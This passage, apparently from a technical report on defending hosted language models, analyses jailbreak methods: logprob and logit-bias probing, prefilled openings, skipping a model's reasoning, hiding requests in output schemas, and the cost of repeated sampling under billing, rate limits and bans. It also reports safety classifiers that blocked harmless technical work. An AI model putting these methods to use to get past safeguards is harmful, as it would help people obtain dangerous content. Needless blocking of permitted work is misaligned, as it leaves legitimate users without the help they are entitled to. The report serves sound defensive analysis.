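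On these estimates, logprobs make the attack 6 to 40 times cheaper. A faster method that Carlini and colleagues used without logprobs took 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 for their best method with them. They put the overall saving at about a factor of ten. Kaneko and Baldwin measured about the same saving for adaptive attacks, but the tasks are too different for one result to confirm the other.

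Finlayson and colleagues argue that high costs may not protect a provider for long. Once an attacker has collected enough complete lists, they can calculate the rest of a new list from a few thousand of its scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would make later lists about 25 times cheaper, with or without logprobs.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

OpenAI had already restricted logprobs in 2023, when it stopped callers from combining them with echo, an API option that returned the prompt along with the answer. Carlini and colleagues cite this restriction as a precedent for their own proposals. Used together, logprobs and echo gave the probability of every token in the prompt. Someone stealing a model would have gotten scores at many positions from a single request. A jailbreaker could also have put a harmful answer in the prompt and read how likely the model was to write it.

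Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers about their attack in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted using logit bias and logprobs together, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

In OpenAI's API, logit bias still affected which tokens the model chose, but it no longer changed the list of top logprobs. Developers noticed almost immediately, and one reported in an OpenAI forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, that banned tokens had been appearing in the list since about 4 March. The developer also noticed that the API could now return 20 logprobs for each position instead of five.

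These changes also affected jailbreaking. Before March 2024, a caller could look up the probability of almost any token by using logit bias to raise the token's score. Adding 10 to the score multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000, which would raise a probability of one in a million to about 2.2%, possibly enough to bring the token into the top five. After the change, the API revealed only the tokens already among the most likely. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, this disabled two earlier jailbreak attacks that depended on logit bias.

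Their own attack still worked because it needed only the top 20 logprobs. The longer list may even have helped similar attacks, since it could show a token signaling agreement that ranked outside the top five. A change that protects a model's weights can therefore leave a jailbreaker with most of the information they need.

### Smaller leaks and the effect of noise

The 20 logprobs can also reveal the number format in which a model's scores were stored, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (ICLR 2026). Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.25. Turning scores into logprobs subtracts the same amount from each one, so the logprobs look like arbitrary decimals, but the gaps between them are still multiples of 0.25. Real formats have finer and less regular steps, but a program can search for the amount that, when added back, makes all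 20 values fit the format.

The results suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit scores, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. The method could help customers notice if a provider switched to a cheaper way of running a model. Zhang and colleagues considered the leak minor and saw little risk in publishing it, partly because the leading providers had already stopped returning logprobs for their newest models.

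Leaked hidden prompts are a more serious loss for the developers who wrote them. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes a method that recovers hidden prompts from the model's token probabilities over several steps of an answer. As with model stealing, the attacker gets confidential information that may or may not help with a later jailbreak.

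A provider could keep logprobs available but add random noise to them. Zhang and colleagues say this would completely defeat their method, which depends on exact values. Carlini and colleagues also listed noise among the defences against model stealing.

Noise is weaker protection against a jailbreak search, because the attacker only needs to know which of two prompts is better. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a helpful change to the prompt doubles a small probability, which raises its logprob by about 0.7. With one request per prompt, the noise in the comparison is as large as the improvement. If the attacker averages ten requests per prompt, the improvement is about three times as large as the noise. The search still works but needs roughly ten times as many requests. Averaging fails if the API always adds the same noise to the same prompt, although an attacker could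 try averaging over trivial variations of the prompt, such as extra spaces.

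## What removing prefill achieves

Andriushchenko and colleagues used logprobs to search for a prompt that would make a model begin its response with a word of agreement. With prefill, the caller can write that word directly. The benefit of removing prefill depends on what the model does after such an opening and on what other ways an attacker has to produce one.

### Why a supplied opening weakens refusal

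The usual explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Their evidence comes from testing two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

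Both models nearly always refuse in the same few words. Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The researchers then tested the base models, which had learned to continue text but had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its response with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%, and the same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Even a model without safety training can finish a refusal, so safety training can produce good results on ordinary tests just by getting the model to start one.

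Qi and colleagues also compared each safety-trained model's token-by-token predictions with those of its base model on harmful answers that another model had written. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

They blame the training methods. People who write example answers for a model to imitate don't write refusals that begin halfway through a set of harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards and penalties for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what would have followed.

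This splits the per-attempt probability into two parts,

p = a × b,

where a is the chance that the model opens with agreement and b is the chance that an answer with such an opening turns out harmful. Prefill sets a to 1. In the invented example from the start of the report, a is 0.2% and b is 50%. The table shows what happens if training divides one or the other by ten.

| Model | a | b | Expected attempts without prefill | Expected attempts with prefill |
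|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2% | 50% | 1,000 | 2 |
| Refuses more often at the start | 0.02% | 50% | 10,000 | 2 |
| Recovers more often after agreeing | 0.2% | 5% | 10,000 | 20 |

A test with plain requests can't distinguish the second model from the third. Removing prefill multiplies the attacker's expected attempts by 1/a, so it is worth most on a model that rarely agrees by itself. (The calculation assumes that the attacker's opening works as well as one the model might have written. An attacker can try several openings and keep the best, which would make prefill more useful than this.)

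### Training the model to recover

To lower b, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the training response was a refusal from the start. The rest of the time, it began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers, to keep its other behavior from changing.

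| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (searching for a string to add to the prompt) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling with varied temperature, top-p and top-k | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model was only slightly less helpful in ordinary use. On a standard comparison of helpfulness, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

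The 2023 attack by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, in the last row of the table, matters most for repeated sampling. A model that can recover from an unlucky first token is also harder to break by resampling. On the requests from the 2023 study, the attack's success rate fell even further, from 84.3% to 1.0%.

Recovery training only halved GCG's success rate on these requests. GCG searches for an added string that makes the model begin its response by agreeing. If only that opening mattered, the training should have reduced GCG's success about as much as it reduced prefill's. The added string probably affects later tokens as well.

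The prefills stopped at 40 tokens, well inside the range the model had trained on, so these results don't show how it handles prefills longer than those in training. The prefill figures also don't show how well repeated attempts would work. Depending on how the 2.8% is spread across requests, 100 attempts at each could break anywhere from about 3% to 94% of them.

Later work has tried to make models refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with a standard method on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, the staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, and the paper attributes better resistance to prefill to this difference.

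*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Its training method lowered the average attack success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models were at or below 5.5% after training, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%. The paper acknowledges that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefill.

Such training has to generalise beyond the particular phrases it uses. *INSEP* (2026) therefore trains with 86 different openings and tests with others. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening, while disrupting the internal signal that normally triggers refusal, so that the model can't rely on that signal alone.

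*J-Anchor* (2026) tests its defence with much longer prefills, the first 500 tokens of answers from a version of Gemma 3 27B modified not to refuse. This is a demanding test of depth but a slightly odd threat, because an attacker with a model that will write the first 500 tokens could use it to write the rest, unless the target has information the other model lacks.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal state at that point. A simple classifier could use that state to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and the difference became clearer as the answer went on. The internal state apparently reflects whether an answer is harmful even when the model keeps writing it. Someone running a downloaded copy of the model can leave this check out, as with any external filter.

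### Prefill against 115 plain attempts

Struppek and colleagues made the largest comparison of prefill with simple repetition. They tested 50 open-weight models on 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They sent each request 115 times with prefill, using five versions of each of 23 strategies for writing the opening, and 115 times without prefill as a control.

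Two automatic judges graded each answer without seeing the prefill. One gave a yes or no, and the other scored how much practical help the answer offered. An attempt counted only if the first judge said yes and the second gave at least four out of five.

The table shows the share of requests broken at least once, for the larger models trained as assistants. The middle column uses only the five versions of the strategy that worked best on each model.

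| Model | 115 plain attempts | 5 prefilled attempts, best strategy | 115 prefilled attempts, all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 82% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
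| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 2% | 43% | 84% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, normal reasoning | 0.6% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 30% | 91% | 100% |

Prefill made the most difference on models that reliably refuse direct requests. On the largest Qwen3-2507 Instruct model, 115 plain attempts broke one request out of 179, while five prefilled attempts broke 157. On DeepSeek-R1, plain repetition already broke most of the requests, so prefill could add little. Prefill still reduced the number of attempts needed. On Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, five prefilled attempts broke the same number of requests as 115 plain ones (93%).

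Thirteen of the 50 models were base models, which have little or no training in refusal. Repeated sampling alone succeeded on 70% to 98% of requests to these models, so they are of little use for measuring the effect of prefill. Among the others, larger models were generally no harder to break than smaller ones from the same family.

#### How fair the comparison is

The prefilled attempts also varied in wording, while the control sent the same prompt every time. Hughes and colleagues found that varying a prompt can by itself break many more requests than resending it. Variety is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.6% to 88% in five attempts, but a control with 115 garbled prompts would have been a tougher test. The figures in the middle column also apply only if the attacker knows in advance which strategy suits the model.

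Averaged over six recent models, the best prefill strategy succeeded on 73.7% of requests, while a generic sentence of agreement succeeded on only 19.6%. The simplest form of the attack is therefore much less effective than it was, but openings tied to the request did better.

Whether an attack on a reasoning model succeeds often depends on whether the model's reasoning counts as part of its answer. These models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the prefill normally went at the start of that reasoning. Successful attacks on several of them, including DeepSeek-R1, typically produced the harmful material in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted this as a success, which is reasonable for a downloaded model whose user can read everything, but a hosted service that hides the reasoning would reveal less of the harmful material.

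The same issue may explain some of DeepSeek-R1's 83% attack success rate without prefill. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning, plain attempts succeeded on only 14% of the requests. With reasoning left on, they succeeded on 22% of a second, broader set of 313 requests.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, success with all strategies would have been 96% according to one judge alone and 100% according to the other. The two agreed that an answer was harmful for only 75% of the requests. The researchers read some of the answers and found a few judging mistakes in both directions, but they didn't check whether the instructions in them would work.

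#### Reasoning as a partial defence

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, resisted attacks fairly well when researchers put the prefill in its reasoning. When they skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the attack succeeded at least once on every request. Skipping the reasoning without any further prefill raised the success rate from 0.6% to 30%. A caller who can end the model's reasoning controls part of its output, much as with prefill.

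Skipping the reasoning also made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. Its score on a mathematics test fell from its usual 96% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy. That may matter little to an attacker who wants facts, but it would matter for a request that needs several steps of reasoning. The two Qwen3-Next models, which still reasoned after the prefill, lost little except with openings that broke up the text.

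An opening tailored to the model worked even better. On GPT-OSS-120B, a tailored prefill in the reasoning stage succeeded on 92% of requests, where the best general strategy succeeded on 17%, and it lowered the mathematics score by only about five points. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, tailoring raised success from 32% to 55%, and to 84% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short. These models would therefore be less resistant to an attacker who had studied them than their results against general strategies suggest.

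### Where the weakness goes

Removing prefill returns a to the level set by the model's training and does not change b. If a hosted model behaved like DeepSeek-R1 in the control, an attacker could go back to plain repetition and lose little. If it behaved like Qwen3-2507 Instruct, repetition would be a very poor substitute for prefill, and the attacker would need another way to get past the opening of the response.

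One way to get an agreeable opening without prefill is through the prompt. Qi and colleagues point out that GCG and similar searches exploit the same shallow refusal, since they look for prompt text that makes such an opening likely. The attacker then has to search for that text instead of supplying the opening directly. Searching on an open-weight model and reusing the result could reduce the cost of the search, as it did for Andriushchenko and colleagues.

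A caller can also send a conversation history that includes turns the model never wrote. Anthropic calls this full-turn prefill and describes it as less powerful than partial-turn prefill, where the model has to continue an unfinished answer. With full-turn prefill, the model still begins its own answer and has a chance to refuse.

#### Structured outputs

In its migration guide for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells developers to replace prefill with structured outputs or instructions in the system prompt. Structured outputs make an answer fit a format the caller specifies, usually as a schema listing the fields and each one's type. According to *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025), providers do this partly by training models on structured data and partly by constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens the model can choose.

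At each step, constrained decoding works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and removes the rest. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one:

P′(i) = P(i) / Σ_allowed P(j).

If a refusal token has a probability of 99.8% and the format rules it out, the tokens that shared the other 0.2% now share 100%. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) describes this in general terms as a change in the set of possible answers while the prompt and the model stay the same.

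Requiring an output format usually has a milder effect than prefill. A format that asks for a field called "answer" doesn't commit the model to agreeing, because the model can write a refusal in the field. Prefill also puts words of agreement into the text the model continues from, which a format need not do. The risk grows as the format leaves less room to decline. An API can reduce this risk by reporting refusals separately from the text. Anthropic's API has a "refusal" stop reason, which in principle lets a refusal reach the caller without fitting the requested format.

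Attackers can also put harmful content in the output format. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* demonstrates attacks that move some or all of a forbidden request from the prompt into the schema, where a filter that reads only prompts would miss it. A provider that replaces prefill with structured outputs therefore needs to check the schema as well as the prompt. A filter on the finished answer would help against both prefill and schema attacks, because it doesn't depend on how the answer began. Other researchers have used constrained decoding to enforce safety rules.

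Anthropic has since withdrawn a related control. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says the model no longer supports forced tool use, a setting that made a model call an outside function instead of replying in words. Developers can still use structured outputs, and can still require any function call the model makes to follow a schema.

#### Other hosts

Whether an attacker can find prefill elsewhere depends on who controls the model. Claude's parameters aren't public, and the removal seems to apply everywhere customers can use the model. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a maker of agent-building software, treats prefill as unavailable for the newer Claude models on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's services.

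Struppek and colleagues report that several providers' APIs support prefill for open-weight models. If one host removed it, an attacker could move to another or download the model. Someone with the parameters doesn't need prefill, because they can edit the model to remove its refusals. The researchers also tested copies of three models modified in this way. These gave harmful answers to 78% to 98% of the requests, roughly what prefill achieved with all strategies available.

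### Stated and inferred reasons for the removal

Anthropic's documentation gives only a practical reason for removing prefill, which is that most developers no longer need it. The migration guide gives no reason. Anthropic was more open about why it limited edited conversations, citing distillation.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to giving a safety reason. Anthropic tests its models with an auditor, another model that runs about 2,400 simulated investigations and looks for bad behaviour. The auditor can still use partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.6 because it sometimes helps draw out information about the model. But Anthropic tells the scoring model that bad behaviour after such a prefill is not "an opportunity for real-world misuse", since the public can't use partial-turn prefill on Opus 4.6. Many of the scores therefore exclude such behaviour.

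Anthropic probably saw a safety benefit in removing prefill. The card calls partial-turn prefill the more powerful technique and treats its absence from the public API as blocking a form of misuse, but that is an effect of the decision and doesn't establish the motive. There may also have been an engineering reason, because starting an answer with the caller's words is awkward when the model reasons before it replies. That explanation is weakened by the fact that Opus 4.6 reasoned first only if the developer turned that on.

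Anthropic still tests full-turn prefill, with mixed results. Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable to it than Opus 4.5, but Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefill than Sonnet 4.6. The Opus comparison covers only complete turns, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 had learned to recover when a user wrote the opening of its response, or whether users could just no longer write one.

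## What an attempt costs: several completions per call, discounts and billed refusals

Without prefill, an attacker may have to go back to repetition, and the price of an attempt then matters as much as its chance of success. Providers charge by the token, and output costs more than input. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 as input and $20 as output. With a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 400, one attempt costs

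500 × $0.000004 + 400 × $0.00002 = $0.002 + $0.008 = $0.01,

or one cent. The table applies the same calculation to other current models, with OpenAI's prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One attempt | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 2 cents | $200 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 2 cents | $200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1 cent | $100 |
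| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | 0.5 cents | $50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.025 cents | $2.50 |

These prices have been falling. The same attempt on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, cost 3.75 cents. Some newer Claude models split the same text into about 30% more tokens, which offsets part of the reduction.

The one-cent figure applies to attempts that get a full answer. When p is small, most attempts fail, and a refusal of a sentence or two may be only 50 tokens long. Such a refusal costs 0.3 cents, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $30 if nearly all of them ended this way.

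Reasoning raises the price of an attempt. It is always on in Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and Anthropic bills reasoning tokens as output even if the customer doesn't see them. A thousand reasoning tokens cost two cents, which triples the price of a full attempt. But the model adjusts how much it reasons, and a caller can ask for less, so a flat refusal may use far fewer.

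### Several answers to one prompt

With the n-completions setting, ten answers from one call give the same chance of success as ten calls with the same prompt. Only the price can differ. If the provider charges for the prompt once, the cost per answer is

input cost / n + output cost.

In the Opus 5.5 example, sharing the prompt among ten answers would lower the cost of each from 1 cent to 0.82 cents, a saving of 18%. The saving cannot exceed 20%, because the other 80% of the bill is for output.

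OpenAI's `n` setting allows up to 128 answers per request, though its newer models reject it. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *How does `n` parameter work in chat completions?* says the company bills the prompt only once per request, but this is not an official statement.

The saving is larger when the input makes up more of the bill. With 50-token refusals, requesting ten answers per call would cut the price of each answer by 60%. With a 10,000-token prompt and 400-token answers, it would cut the price by 75%.

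All ten answers come from the same wording, however, which is a drawback for an attacker who garbles the text. When Hughes and colleagues repeated garbled prompts that had already worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46% of the repeats succeeded. If we simplify by assuming that each garbled version either works 46% of the time or never works, ten answers to one version have about the same chance of at least one success as 2.2 attempts with different versions. At Opus 5.5 prices, the ten answers cost 8.2 cents and the 2.2 attempts cost 2.2 cents.

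On Gemini 1.5 Pro, where only 15% of the repeats worked, ten answers would be about as effective as 5.4 separate attempts. The setting could then save money if most of the answers were short refusals. Biroli's results were also more favourable to an attacker who draws several answers per version.

### Batch and caching discounts

Batch services offer a bigger discount to customers who submit many requests together and collect the answers later. Anthropic's *Batch processing* gives a 50% discount on all active models, including Opus 5.5, and allows up to 100,000 requests in a batch. Most batches finish within an hour. Ten thousand attempts would fit in one batch and cost $50.

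OpenAI's terms are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the batch price as half the standard rate, and the company's price list also shows half-price rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. On several models, OpenAI discounts background requests by 30% if they can wait up to two hours and by 40% if they can wait up to eight.

These services suit resampling better than adaptive attacks, which have to wait for each round of answers. At an hour per round, a search with 100 rounds would take about four days.

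Prompt caching lowers the price of repeated input. The provider stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and reuses it when another request begins with exactly the same text. On Opus 5.5, storing the text for five minutes costs 125% of the normal input price and reading it costs 5%, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. Each reuse renews the five minutes at no extra charge.

Anthropic doesn't cache prompts shorter than 512 tokens on this model, so the 500-token prompt in the example can't be cached. If it were 12 tokens longer, caching would reduce the cost of an attempt to about 0.81 cents. Caching saves about as much on a repeated prompt as requesting several completions per call would, and it doesn't require that setting.

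| 10,000 full answers from Opus 5.5 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Standard price, plus 1,000 reasoning tokens each | $300 |
| Standard price | $100 |
| Ten answers per prompt, if the prompt were billed once | $82 |
| Prompt caching, with the prompt lengthened to 512 tokens | $81 |
| Batch | $50 |
| Batch with prompt caching | $41 to $49 |

The last row is a range because batch requests run in parallel and don't always find the stored text. Anthropic reports that users typically get a match for 30% to 98% of requests.

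OpenAI's recent models have a higher minimum prompt length for caching, at 1,024 tokens. Reading cached tokens costs 5% of the input price on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and 10% on most of the others. OpenAI's guide gives a formula for deciding whether to lengthen a short prompt to reach the minimum. Over 10,000 requests to GPT-6.2 Astra, lengthening saves money for any repeated prompt of more than about 51 tokens. IntuitionLabs reports a 90% discount on cached tokens for Google's models from Gemini 2.5 onwards.

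Caching saves little on garbled prompts, because the stored text is useful only up to the first changed character. It can save much more when a long, fixed passage comes before the garbled request. Hughes and colleagues placed a hundred invented exchanges before their requests, which cut the number of attempts needed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a factor of 28. If such a passage were 10,000 tokens long, it would raise the price of an attempt at Opus 5.5 rates from one cent to five, so the cost per success would fall by a factor of only 5.6. With the passage cached, an attempt would cost 1.2 cents, and the cost per success would fall by a factor of about 23.

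### Who pays for a refusal

A refusal can come from the model or from a safety classifier. The model writes its refusal as ordinary output. The classifier is a separate program that checks requests and answers and can stop them. When it stops a request before the model has written anything, the provider has to decide whether to charge for it.

Anthropic has changed how it bills refusals twice in 2026. On 2 June it stopped charging for refusals made before any output. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the model's classifiers as "deliberately conservative". They sometimes blocked harmless technical work, so customers could have the API pass a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8. Free refusals meant that these customers didn't pay twice for the same request.

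On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for early refusals in three categories: biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. *Refusals and fallback* gives the purpose as "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them, and it may change the list as its measurements change. Early refusals over cyberattacks and other harms are still free. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

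Free refusals change the attacker's arithmetic completely. If a failed attempt costs f and a successful one costs s, the expected bill up to the first success is

f × (1 − p) / p + s.

When f is zero, the attacker pays only s, the price of one successful answer, however many attempts it takes. When Anthropic bills a refusal made before any output, f is the price of the input alone, which is 0.2 cents for 500 tokens on Opus 5.5. The table assumes that a classifier stops every failed attempt before any output.

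| Per-attempt probability | Expected bill, free refusals | Expected bill, billed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.01 | $0.21 |
| 0.1% | $0.01 | $2.01 |
| 0.01% | $0.01 | $20 |
| One in a million | $0.01 | $2,000 |

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.1% of succeeding, billing for refusals makes a success about 200 times more expensive, but the total is still only two dollars. Billing for refusals matters more when an attacker needs many successes or p is very small.

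Free refusals are also useful to an adaptive attacker, who can test different wordings against the classifier and pay only when one gets through. The API makes this easier by naming the category that caused each refusal. Under the rules in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, these refusals didn't count against the account's rate limit either. Refusals in every category now count, whether or not they are billed.

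#### The wrongly refused customer

A customer whose harmless request triggers a billed refusal pays for the input and gets no answer, but the charge is small for a short prompt. If a company sends a million 500-token requests to Opus 5.5 and the classifiers wrongly refuse one in 10,000, the company pays a total of 20 cents for the refused requests.

The charge grows with the length of the prompt, though, and legitimate prompts can be long. A biologist who sends 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay 80 cents for a refusal, 400 times as much as an attacker with a 500-token prompt. Caching would reduce that if the papers had been sent before. If another model takes over, the customer also pays for the second request. Anthropic gives a credit so that the customer doesn't pay to store the same conversation twice. For about an hour, Anthropic can also send later turns straight to the second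 model, which avoids another billed refusal.

Charging for refusals only where false positives are rare is a sensible way to limit these losses. But harmless security work often resembles an attack, so early refusals in the cyber category remain free for attackers as well as security testers.

### Dollars per successful attack

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported total costs that appear to cover all 159 requests in the test set. Dividing the cost of 10,000 attempts by the number of requests broken gives a rough cost per success of $2 on GPT-4o mini, $6 on GPT-4o, $11 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $43 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

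Much of that money went on grading the answers, which has since become much cheaper. At current prices, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read 1,000 tokens of instructions and answer for about a hundredth of a cent, although a cheap judge may make more mistakes. A classifier refusal needs no judge because the API labels it.

An average also doesn't show how much the hardest requests cost. In the earlier worked example, p followed a beta distribution with an average of 1%. The table shows the costs for that example at one cent per attempt, assuming the attacker stops trying a request once an attempt succeeds.

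| Attempts at each request | Share of requests newly broken | Cost per newly broken request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 78% | $4.60 |
| 1,001 to 4,000 | 11% | $41 |
| 4,001 to 16,000 | 5.5% | $161 |

An attacker who will accept any harmful answer pays the first price, but one who wants a particular answer won't know beforehand whether it is one of the expensive ones.

### How far price deters

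Sums like these might deter someone who is only curious, particularly if the provider bills for refusals, but they are unlikely to stop anyone planning a serious crime. A person trying to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment, skill and time, so a few hundred dollars of API charges would be a small part of the total cost. Price matters more for misuse such as spam, which needs many answers and earns little from each, because the charges could exceed the proceeds.

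Distillation campaigns give some idea of how much expense organised groups will accept. These groups need answers in bulk, so the price of each answer should matter more to them than to a jailbreaker who wants only one. Anthropic says such campaigns still often run on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, so the groups evidently expect the results to be worth the expense or have found ways to avoid some of it.

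An attacker can avoid paying by using a stolen API key. The key's owner gets the bill, so charging for refusals punishes the victim. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting customers restrict their keys to approved internet addresses, which makes a leaked key harder to use. Open-weight models also limit how much prices can deter attackers, because an attacker has no reason to pay more for a hosted answer than it would cost to get an equally useful one from a downloaded model.

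A provider could charge more for a refusal than it costs to compute. At a dollar per refusal, an attacker whose attempts succeed with probability p = 0.1% would pay about $1,000 per success, but every wrongly refused customer would pay the dollar too. Anthropic charges only its normal rates for refusals. At one cent per attempt, a single harmful answer would cost $10,000 only if p were as low as one in a million.

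## Whether rate limits and account checks hold

When 10,000 attempts on Opus 5.5 cost about $100, price alone will stop few attackers, so a provider may want to limit the attempts themselves. A rate limit slows the attempts but doesn't reduce their total number. At 50 requests a minute, 10,000 attempts take 200 minutes, or 20 minutes if the attacker uses ten accounts. A ban limits the total. If the provider closes an account after a certain number of flags (warnings from an automatic check that a request looks harmful), the attacker has to get another account or stop.

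### How many attempts one account allows

Current rate limits are far above 50 requests a minute. The lowest standard limits in Anthropic's *Rate limits* allow an organisation 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute on Opus 5.5. With 400-token answers, the output limit allows 1,000 attempts a minute, so 10,000 attempts take ten minutes. If nearly all the answers are 50-token refusals, the request limit sets the pace and the attempts take two and a half minutes. Adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning to each 400-token answer would increase the time from ten minutes to 35.

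Anthropic raised its limits on 26 June 2026, when it merged its usage tiers into three, called Start, Build and Scale. Most organisations moved up a tier and none got lower limits. New organisations may begin in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention.

Each tier also has a monthly spending cap, which limits total attempts. Google has similar caps for its Gemini API. The table's OpenAI figures come from Respan, a software vendor. OpenAI's *Rate limits* confirms that the first paid tier starts at $5 in purchases.

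| Provider | Monthly cap, lowest standard paid tier | Attempts at one cent each | Monthly cap, highest listed tier | How an account moves up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500 | 50,000 | $200,000 | Usage history and account standing |
| OpenAI | $500 | 50,000 | $200,000 | $100, then $500, in total purchases |
| Google | $250 | 25,000 | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $100 paid and 3 days, then $1,000 paid and 30 days |

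An attacker who can make 50,000 attempts before reaching a $500 cap can expect 50 harmful answers if each attempt succeeds with a probability p of 0.1%. If p is one in a million, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of getting even one. The caps therefore matter mainly for models that are already very hard to break.

The rules for moving to a higher tier also affect how well rate limits hold. OpenAI counts purchases, so an attacker who has spent $500 on failed attempts qualifies for the top tier. Google also requires a waiting period. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase moves an account up, but customers can ask for higher limits once they use half of their current ones.

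A spending cap also doesn't limit attempts that cost nothing, such as unbilled early refusals. Only the per-minute limit restricts these, and 4,000 a minute adds up to more than 170 million a month.

Some providers also limit sudden increases in traffic. OpenAI may reject requests from a customer whose traffic rises too fast, even if it stays within the ordinary limits. Its rule of thumb is that customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. An attacker already at that rate could make 2,000 attempts a minute with 500-token prompts, or 10,000 in five minutes, without any further increase.

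Google's version is stricter, limiting spending over any ten minutes to $10 in the first paid tier. At one cent each, 10,000 attempts would take about 100 minutes. One version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns of "acceleration limits" on sharp increases in usage. The version that lists Opus 5.5 doesn't mention them, but says Anthropic may enforce a per-minute limit second by second.

### What a ban adds to the cost

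Bans bring the price of a new account into the cost formula. Let q be the share of attempts that the provider flags, B the number of flags that leads to a ban, and A the price of a new account. An account lasts B/q attempts on average, so accounts add A × q/B to the price of each attempt. The expected cost of a success becomes

(c + A × q / B) / p.

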